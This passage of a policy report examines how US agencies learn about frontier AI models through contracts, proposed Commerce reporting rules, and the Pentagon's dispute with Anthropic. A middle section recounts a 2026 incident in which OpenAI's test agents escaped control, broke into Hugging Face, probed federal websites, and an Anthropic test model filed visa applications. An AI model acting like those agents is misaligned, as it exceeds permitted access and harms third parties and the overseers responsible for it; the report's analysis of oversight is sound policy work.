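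The public will seldom see the figure, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information and properly classified records. Title 10 of the U.S. Code further protects companies seeking an OTA. Under the Act, the Pentagon does not have to release their proposals and supporting documents, or business plans and technical information they submitted in confidence, until five years after receiving them.

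The shield covers what a company submits in a process that could lead to an award. A briefing six months after signing may not qualify, in which case the Pentagon would have to rely on the general exemptions. The shield prevents others from compelling a release, but it does not forbid the Pentagon to publish. An official who wanted to publish would still have to consider the Trade Secrets Act and any promise of confidentiality in the agreement.

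Officials can probably share what they discover about a released model more widely than what a company tells them about its plans. If Pentagon staff test a released model and count its errors, the company will struggle to call the results its trade secret because it did not supply them. The licence may still limit what officials can share. For commercial software bought outside GSA's schedule, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Commercial computer software* (2026) requires the contract to address the government's right to disclose the software, among other uses.

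### Are agencies "buying blind"?

Tillipman thinks the government too often buys AI without securing the information needed to judge it. She calls this "buying blind", also the title of her article on corruption risk in federal AI purchases. According to GW TAI (2026), a George Washington University programme, she first approached AI as a way to reduce risk in procurement but came to worry about how agencies were buying it.

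In her view, the fast commercial routes weaken both sides. Suppliers struggle to enforce limits on how the government uses their models, and the government struggles to get audit rights, transparency and protection against dependence on one supplier. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic drew attention to companies restricting the government, but she thinks the government's failure to protect itself will have larger consequences.

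Toh and Ayoub (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. They found that the Pentagon often hides basic facts from Congress and the public, including which AI systems it is adopting and how well they work. Its inventories of AI projects are secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. Because many of the systems are proprietary, Toh and Ayoub also question whether the Pentagon itself has the data to check them properly before buying and monitor them afterwards.

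Their evidence is strongest on secrecy toward the public. They ask whether the Pentagon itself lacks data, but an outsider can hardly answer that when the contracts and test results are secret. They look mainly at targeting, surveillance and drones, which the military often buys as complete systems. Their findings may not apply to a chatbot subscription, where officials can test the product directly but have fewer rights to demand documents.

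Defenders of commercial buying argue that the government gets better technology faster if it accepts the same terms as other customers. The policy dates from a 1994 law meant to let the government buy more like a business. Congress wrote the rules for prototype OTAs with a similar aim. To use one, the Pentagon normally has to involve a newcomer to defence work or a non-profit research institution in a significant role, work with small businesses, or get others to pay at least a third of the cost.

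This argument has some force for frontier AI, because suppliers could do without the small awards on offer. But there is little evidence that questions about training would drive companies away. The best-known departure is Google's from Project Maven, an early military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not seek follow-on work after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter objecting to warfare technology, so its departure is weak evidence of how companies respond to paperwork. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which recruits technology firms, had 60 applicants for one AI project the following year, and its head saw no shortage of willing companies.

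In 2024, AI companies accepted the principle of reporting to the Commerce Department. The Pentagon might therefore lose few suppliers if it asked a narrow question and protected the answer well. It would probably risk losing more if it demanded model weights or broad rights over a company's technology.

Goodwin and Salem would use negotiated contracts when AI helps an agency write rules. For routine purchases, they suggest streamlining the same negotiated process rather than starting with Part 12. The Pentagon could instead keep standard terms for office chatbots and ask for notice of major training runs only in its larger agreements with frontier developers, which each developer would still have to sign.

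## How does a customer's view differ from a regulator's oversight of training?

A company can turn down a contract that requires information about its training runs and still sell its models to everyone else. Under the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a company that refused to answer would have risked civil and criminal penalties. Officials with that legal power would learn different things than officials with a contract, and usually much earlier.

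### Seven points of comparison

The table compares a federal customer in 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that would have collected the reports. BIS never finalized its rule, so its column describes the rule as proposed.

| Point | BIS under its proposed rule | A federal customer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those above the computing threshold | Those that sell to the government |
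| When they must speak | Up to six months before a run | Usually from the sale onwards |
| What they must say | Answers to BIS's questions about runs, security, weights and tests | Whatever the contract lists |
| Whether they can refuse | Only by risking penalties | Yes, unless they have promised an answer |
| What officials can do with bad news | Ask more questions and probably warn other agencies | Ask for a fix, stop using the product or end the contract |
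| What officials want | Early warning of dangerous models | A product that works, soon |
| Who else learns of it | Other agencies with an official reason, but not the public | Often nobody outside the office that manages the contract |

A customer can stop learning about a company when their relationship ends. A reporting duty based on the computing power used in training would have covered Anthropic both before and after the Pentagon fell out with it in February 2026. It would also have covered a company that trained a huge model for its own search engine and never offered it to an agency.

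A customer's view differs from a regulator's in timing, even when a purchase covers future models. GSA's long ChatGPT discount probably does cover them, but OpenAI can start training one without telling GSA.

Disclosure requirements matter most when something goes wrong before release. If a thief had copied the weights of a half-trained model, BIS could have asked how the company had protected them, because Biden's order listed that subject. GSA's seven-day notice covers only models in government use, so the company could probably leave the theft unreported without breaching that part of GSA's clause.

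In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sent "compulsory orders" to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI for information about their investments and partnerships, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*. The companies could not avoid the questions by giving up a sale, as they could with a government customer, because the FTC was not buying anything from them.

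Neither a customer nor BIS could do much about the problems it learned of in a model. If an agency's testers found that a chatbot would help employees break into each other's accounts, the agency could cancel its subscription, but the company's other customers would go on using the product. Under its proposed rule, BIS could have collected information but not stopped a training run or a release. To restrict a model, officials need some other power or enough influence to make the company comply. In 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process.

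Buyers also need the model for their own work. A Pentagon official who hears that a model sometimes ignores instructions has to weigh the warning against Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models. BIS would not have been waiting to use the model, but it is not purely a safety office, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

If four companies each mentioned a large training run to a different Pentagon office, perhaps nobody would notice that all four runs were starting in the same quarter. BIS would have received all four notices and could have compared them. The public would have learned little in either case.

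### A constructed example: 330 days of warning or none

In this hypothetical example, a company that sells to the Pentagon starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on day 0, having planned it well ahead, and finishes it on day 120. Its staff then use the model internally until the company releases it on day 210. For simplicity, a quarter is 90 days and six months is 180.

The company's quarterly notices to BIS are due 210, 120 and 30 days before the training run starts, and 60 and 150 days after. The company can leave the run out of the first notice because it is more than six months away, but must report it in the second. If BIS sends its questions the day it receives the second notice, the answers are due 30 days later, which is 90 days before the run starts.

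| Day | Inside the company | Reporting rule | Customer | 30 days' early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −120 | Staff are preparing the run | BIS learns that a run is planned | No notice required | No notice required |
| −90 | Staff are preparing the run | BIS has answers about the plan and its security | No notice required | No notice required |
| 0 | The run starts | BIS knew it was coming | No notice required | No notice required |
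| 120 | The run ends and internal use begins | BIS can ask about the finished model on day 150 | No notice required | No notice required |
| 180 | Staff are using the model | BIS has any test results it asked for on day 150 | No notice required | Government testers get the model |
| 210 | The company releases the model | BIS can compare the release with earlier reports | Officials can read the system card and try the product | Testers have had 30 days |

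Military users might get the model as late as day 240, because Hegseth's target allows 30 days after release.

The early-access column shows the maximum under the June 2026 executive order, which asks companies to offer advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Companies can decline, so officials may get less time or none.

The model starts to matter when company staff begin using it, so the next table shows time counted back from that date as well as from release.

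| Arrangement | Officials first learn of the model | Warning before release (day 210) | Warning before internal use (day 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Day −120 | 330 days | 240 days |
| Early access | Day 180 | 30 days | None: 60 days late |
| Customer | Day 210 | 0 days | None: 90 days late |
| Customer who also gets a frank briefing on day 45 | Day 45 | 165 days | 75 days |

The 330 days depend on where the run falls in BIS's calendar. If the company plans far enough ahead, the first notice comes 90 to 180 days before the run starts, which gives BIS 300 to 390 days of warning before release. A company that decides on the run 60 days before it starts would first report it on day −30, giving BIS 240 days. If the rule had covered only runs already under way, the first notice would have come on day 60, when the run had passed 10^26 operations, and BIS would have had 150 days.

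The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would know the size and date of the training run long before anyone could tell it what the model could do. Early testers could find out what the model can do, but they would have only a month to act on it. An agency that had to repair its software before a model with new hacking skills went on sale might need both the early notice and the test results.

The briefing on day 45 is voluntary, and its value depends on who speaks and what they disclose. If a researcher tells the Pentagon that the company expects a model this year that finds software flaws far better than the current one, the people who defend military networks get 165 days of warning. That forecast is also more useful to them than the number of operations used in training. If the researcher shows only published charts, the Pentagon gets no warning, and officials could not tell from the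 charts that anything had been left out.

All of these arrangements give the government little view of the 90 days of internal use. During that time the company can use the model to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. Government testers with early access would have the model for the last 30 of those days, and would study the model itself, not the work staff gave it. If the company began training the successor on day 200, customers would get the first model ten days later.

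BIS would have heard about the second run as early as day 60 if the company had planned it by then. BIS would probably have learned that the first model was doing some of the research only if it had asked.

One disclosure about AI research came through securities law. Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In its amended S-1, Anthropic warned that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #193*. The warning is for investors, and officials could read it when everyone else did. They would still have to ask Anthropic which models it was using for AI research and when it planned to train the next one.

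### How officials learned of the July 2026 break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI had lost control of the agents while testing their hacking skills on its own systems. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI said that an internal research model it did not intend to release drove most of the activity. A customer therefore could not have bought or tested the model, as with the one in the example between days 120 and 210.

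The first federal officials known to have learned of the break-in heard about it from the victim, Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it had reported it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published that notice on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but did not yet know whose it was. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cite people familiar with the investigation who said that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. The FBI declined to comment.

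OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about the break-in on or around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Two days later a White House official said that Kratsios, the science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* does not say who briefed him or when. Kratsios may have heard from OpenAI before the public did, from the FBI, or from his own staff after they read the announcement.

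No published account shows that the Pentagon, GSA or any other customer learned of the break-in through a contract. That can't be ruled out, because the companies' briefings to the Pentagon are private. But Reuters' sources say OpenAI did not know before 16 July that its agents were responsible, and if so, it could not have told anyone before then.

By 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began, an internal OpenAI team had noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet when they should not have been, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. In September an independent researcher found that the agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. It is unknown whether OpenAI told any agency about the May problems at the time.

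The proposed BIS rule might not have helped much. Companies would have filed notices quarterly and had 30 days to answer questions, so news of an event in late May could easily have reached BIS after the break-in. A duty to report incidents within days would have suited this case better than one to report training runs. But if the research model's training had passed the threshold, BIS might have learned beforehand that the model existed.

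### What the Senate and the FTC did next

OpenAI commissioned its own review first. OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike was checking its account of the break-in and that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risk, would assess how the models had behaved. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the two groups published 91 pages. It had asked the groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

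The review left a good deal out. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they did not determine when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving, although METR noted unauthorised activity going back to May. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the reviewers could not question the internal model, which took part in 95% of the agents' attack activity. The reviewers reached their own judgements, but OpenAI chose the dates the review covered.

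Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records of how it had dealt with misbehaving models. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same day in response to press reports, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. His request suggests that he thought the agencies lacked that information, even though the government was OpenAI's customer.

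The senators began by sending letters. The Senate can follow a subcommittee chairman's letter with a subpoena, so such a letter has some force, but OpenAI would not have broken the law simply by missing Hawley's deadline. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

The FTC used stronger powers. It opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency has not said whether the break-in prompted the investigation. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers past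 safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. The agency can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties.

FTC investigators can therefore ask about May as well as July, which the outside reviewers could not do in any depth. But they are investigating whether companies misled or harmed consumers, so they have good reason to ask whether OpenAI's safety claims were true but less reason to ask for the date of its next training run. The demands also arrived about three months after the break-in.

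States, too, can investigate and sue without buying anything. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. California sued the company in November over 80 incidents in which it lost control of its models, including the Hugging Face break-in, according to Linford's *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (2026).

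Federal agencies also learned about AI incidents because AI agents had reached their websites. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI disclosed in late September that its models had unexpectedly visited SEC and Census Bureau sites. OpenAI said the models had read only public information and compromised nothing. The agents also tried to hack an Education Department site, according to the headline of DiMolfetta's (2026) *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

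These incidents seem to have moved the administration towards compulsory reporting. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, described reporting and fixing incidents as a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force did not explain how it would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027 if the count began on 4 October, when Trump announced the task force.

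Even a strict incident-reporting rule would apply only after something had gone wrong. In the constructed example, a company whose model behaved well would never have anything to report, and officials would still first see the model at release or in early testing.

### The case for learning as a customer

A BIS official who read that a training run would use 3 × 10^26 operations would still have to work out how the resulting model might affect the safety of a power grid, for example. A network defender who has used three generations of the same company's models on the same task can make a better guess. A regulator could train its staff to make similar judgments, but it would probably have to buy the products for them first.

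Companies may also be franker with a customer than with a regulator. An engineer who wants a prototype to work has good reason to tell the user where the model fails. When a false or incomplete answer can lead to a penalty, lawyers review every sentence, and officials get an accurate reply to exactly the question they asked. They may learn very little if they did not know what to ask. Clayton seems to want to avoid this when he calls for dialogue that is "candid and comprehensive" without holding companies back.

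There is some evidence that companies volunteer bad news. OpenAI admitted in its August report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. But Reuters found that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public, and Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model involved.

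AI Now scientist Heidy Khlaaf points out that militaries have long required an independent assessment of a supplier's claims before relying on a safety-critical system. In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, she criticizes the Pentagon for neglecting this practice with frontier AI. Her comments also suggest that a military buyer that followed it could test more thoroughly than BIS, which planned to collect other people's test results.

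The argument about burden is weaker. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, divided among 15 companies (the most that might have been above the threshold), comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees. BIS asked companies only to give notice and answer questions. It did not ask them to wait for an official's approval, which could delay a training run.

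### When the buyer's aims get in the way

A supplier will talk freely to a customer only if it trusts the customer with the answers. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told a Pentagon contact in June, in confidence, that test agents kept reaching the internet. If the contact had told the FTC, OpenAI would probably have been more guarded at the next meeting, but keeping the secret would have denied Hugging Face a warning that might have helped it. A regulator has an easier choice, because acting on bad news is part of its job and the company knows this when it answers.

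The buyer's superiors may also prefer not to hear that a model is hard to control. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models free of company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. An official who reported this problem in a favoured supplier's next model would give colleagues a reason to delay something the secretary had asked for. Some officials would report it anyway, but the Pentagon has given its staff much clearer orders about speed than about warning the rest of the government.

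The White House has now put a buyer and a regulator on the same task force. Its leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This could help the Pentagon pass what it learns as a customer to officials who can act on it. It might also lead companies to treat friendly meetings with the Pentagon as meetings with the FTC. Another leader, Scott Kupor, wants the government to verify safety claims for itself. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said in an interview, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

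### Contracts as public rules

Tillipman argued in March 2026 that Washington was moving towards "regulation by contract". She means that rules on military AI increasingly come from deals between the Pentagon and individual suppliers, when they should come from statutes or regulations. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and they are not designed for public debate or democratic accountability, or to last as long as a statute.

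Tillipman's main example is OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, which the two sides negotiated in a few days at the end of February. By 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted an internal memo on X announcing new wording against the intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which is how the public learned of the change. Tillipman attributes it to public pressure, including a user boycott and an open letter from OpenAI and Google employees, rather than to any formal legal review.

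She also thinks suppliers get a remedy too late when the government breaks such terms. They usually have to keep working during a dispute and claim afterwards, mostly for money. A decision can take months or years, and ending the contract does not undo what has already happened. She therefore thinks technical controls, such as OpenAI's classifiers, may protect a limit better than the contract's wording.

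The companies wanted the limits on military use that concern Tillipman, and the government resisted them. A clause requiring notice of training runs would benefit the government, so the Pentagon would have a reason to enforce it. Her worry that suppliers lack remedies would therefore matter less. But the Pentagon has no technical control that would alert it to an unreported run. The Pentagon could also remove a briefing from an agreement in a later amendment, and outsiders would not know if the government redacted the page.

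A contract can influence more than the companies that sign it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) notes that the Defense Department is the government's biggest technology buyer and that its requirements can become de facto rules outside military systems. If the Pentagon required every frontier supplier to give notice of large training runs, other buyers might copy the clause and companies might start to treat the notice as routine. A company that sold only to private customers could still ignore the Pentagon's requirement.

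A president's rules can also be short-lived. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty after less than 15 months, while OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement now runs for two years. A statute passed by Congress could give a reporting duty a firmer basis and also cover companies with no federal contract. In August the five senators who complained about the "black-box" process asked the administration to work with Congress on a "durable" framework for evaluating frontier models.

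## What happened to the government's access when it fell out with Anthropic?

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company insisted on two restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic from its contracts and began moving to other suppliers. Yet by mid-April Anthropic had told officials in several agencies about its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and some of them had reportedly begun using it.

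### What the Pentagon had been learning

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The lawsuits that followed the break revealed how this worked. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Much of it comes from sworn statements by Anthropic that the government did not dispute.

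Before a new Claude model went into service, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers each tested it. They gave it prompts that resembled real work and compared the answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic only answered the Pentagon's questions and requests, and did not run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon therefore tested Claude more thoroughly than its public statements about AI testing suggest, although the scores are still secret.

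The test results also stayed valid for longer than they would for an ordinary online service, because Anthropic could not alter a Claude model once the Pentagon had installed it. Nor could Anthropic shut the model down or read the prompts. To change it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon would then test too. Claude Gov had one monitoring safeguard, which scored prompts for risk but could not block an answer, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

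The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had also spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. But nothing in Lin's account shows that the Pentagon knew when Anthropic would train its next model or how large the training run would be.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

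Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Hegseth's January AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts. That same month, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its limits. Biden had used the same act to get reports on training runs, but Hegseth was seeking fewer restrictions on Claude rather than information about it.

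Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump posted his order to the agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, giving the Pentagon and others that needed time to switch six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

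### Why neither side gave way

The Pentagon feared that a supplier could interfere with a military operation. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if it thought the military had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a military software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation.

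Part of this concern holds even if Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off. If a headquarters relied on Claude to sort reports during an attack, and Anthropic's lawyers decided that this counted as autonomous warfare, the Pentagon could be in breach of contract mid-battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

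Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January, he said the limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "failure modes". The company also believed that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

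The two sides disagreed less about how the military should use AI than about who should decide. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If he was right, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in practice.

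Michael has since described the limits more broadly. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The emails and sworn statements before Lin show that only two restrictions were still in dispute when the talks failed.

### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in Lin's court in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on Anthropic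 could not work on Pentagon contracts but could sell to other agencies, MeriTalk reported at the time.

| | Lin's court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| Final ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
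| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin found that the first designation was poorly supported. Michael had finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although the Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin held that the measures violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

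The D.C. Circuit mainly asked whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and found that it was. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals were probably those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

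According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. It did not require the government to show that the company could tamper with a model already in service. The court was therefore worried about training, which the Pentagon cannot observe as a customer. Removing Claude does not solve that problem, because the Pentagon cannot observe how OpenAI and Google train their models either. Officials could have asked to examine more closely how Anthropic trained Claude Gov, but Lin found no record of which milder measures they had considered.

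On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers think this one has better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings for the executive. The request was still pending in the latest public accounts, from late November.

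For now Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic's civilian business, while the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### The move to other suppliers

The Pentagon set a 30 September deadline to finish removing Anthropic. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it finished. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities," which does not rule out other uses.

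The rest of the administration has not always followed the Pentagon's position. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### What officials stopped seeing

Civilian agencies lost access first. On 27 February GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, so agency staff could no longer use it to compare Claude with its rivals on the same task. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. By the end of the following week Treasury staff could not use Claude either.

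The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's order does not describe that work. Few agencies are better placed to judge whether a chatbot could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. If any of the work tested for that danger, the government interrupted it because of a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

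Lin's injunction lifted the civilian ban after 27 days, but it did not require any agency to resume using Claude. GSA signed a new Claude deal in October, so civilian officials can again learn much of what they could learn as customers before the ban.

The Pentagon has lost access more slowly, and its loss will probably last longer. It kept using Claude during the transition, including in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays. It also still has its old test results. But staff who are removing a product have little reason to test its next version, and Anthropic went on releasing new models. If the Pentagon stopped installing new Claude models after February, the Maven users who preferred newer versions of ChatGPT were comparing them with an outdated version of Claude.

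Michael thinks the Pentagon's mistake was to rely on one model. With several suppliers, it can lose one and still use and learn about the others' models. But tests of ChatGPT and Grok cannot show officials what Anthropic's latest model can do.

### Who in government saw Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, 39 days after Trump's order, Anthropic announced Mythos and Project Glasswing, its plan to use the model to strengthen cyber defences. The public record shows that officials learned about Mythos in several ways.

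| Route | What is on record | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct briefings | Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company had access | An unreleased model's behaviour, as the company described it |
| Access for government partners | Anthropic later gave them the model; NSA and NASA reportedly began using it | The model's behaviour at first hand |
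| White House talks | Amodei and senior officials discussed working together on 17 April | Possibly Anthropic's plans for the model |
| CAISI testing | Lin's order does not cover it | Unclear |

From the briefings, officials learned about a model before its release, which they could not have done through an ordinary purchase. Lin's order does not date the briefings or name the officials, so some of the briefings may have taken place before the break. Officials had to rely on Anthropic's account of Mythos until they had the model and could check it themselves.

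The reported users are surprising because NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services around the end of February, and the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because the model was particularly good at finding and fixing software flaws. Michael had written the case against Anthropic, but he evidently thought the government could not ignore this model.

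The access did not depend on an ordinary sale either. Anthropic told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers, and was in frequent contact with several agencies about Mythos. News reports around the time of the White House meeting said the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos.

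CAISI may also have tested Mythos under its voluntary agreements. Several Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products in early March, but it is unclear whether CAISI was one of them. Even if it was, it would not need a subscription to test models under a separate agreement.

There is no public evidence that anyone in government knew about Mythos while Anthropic was training it. Lin was deciding whether the ban was legal, so she had little reason to discuss training. But all the known contacts were about a finished model, so they resemble early access more than the advance notice that the Commerce Department proposed to require in 2024.

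### What a sale can and cannot secure

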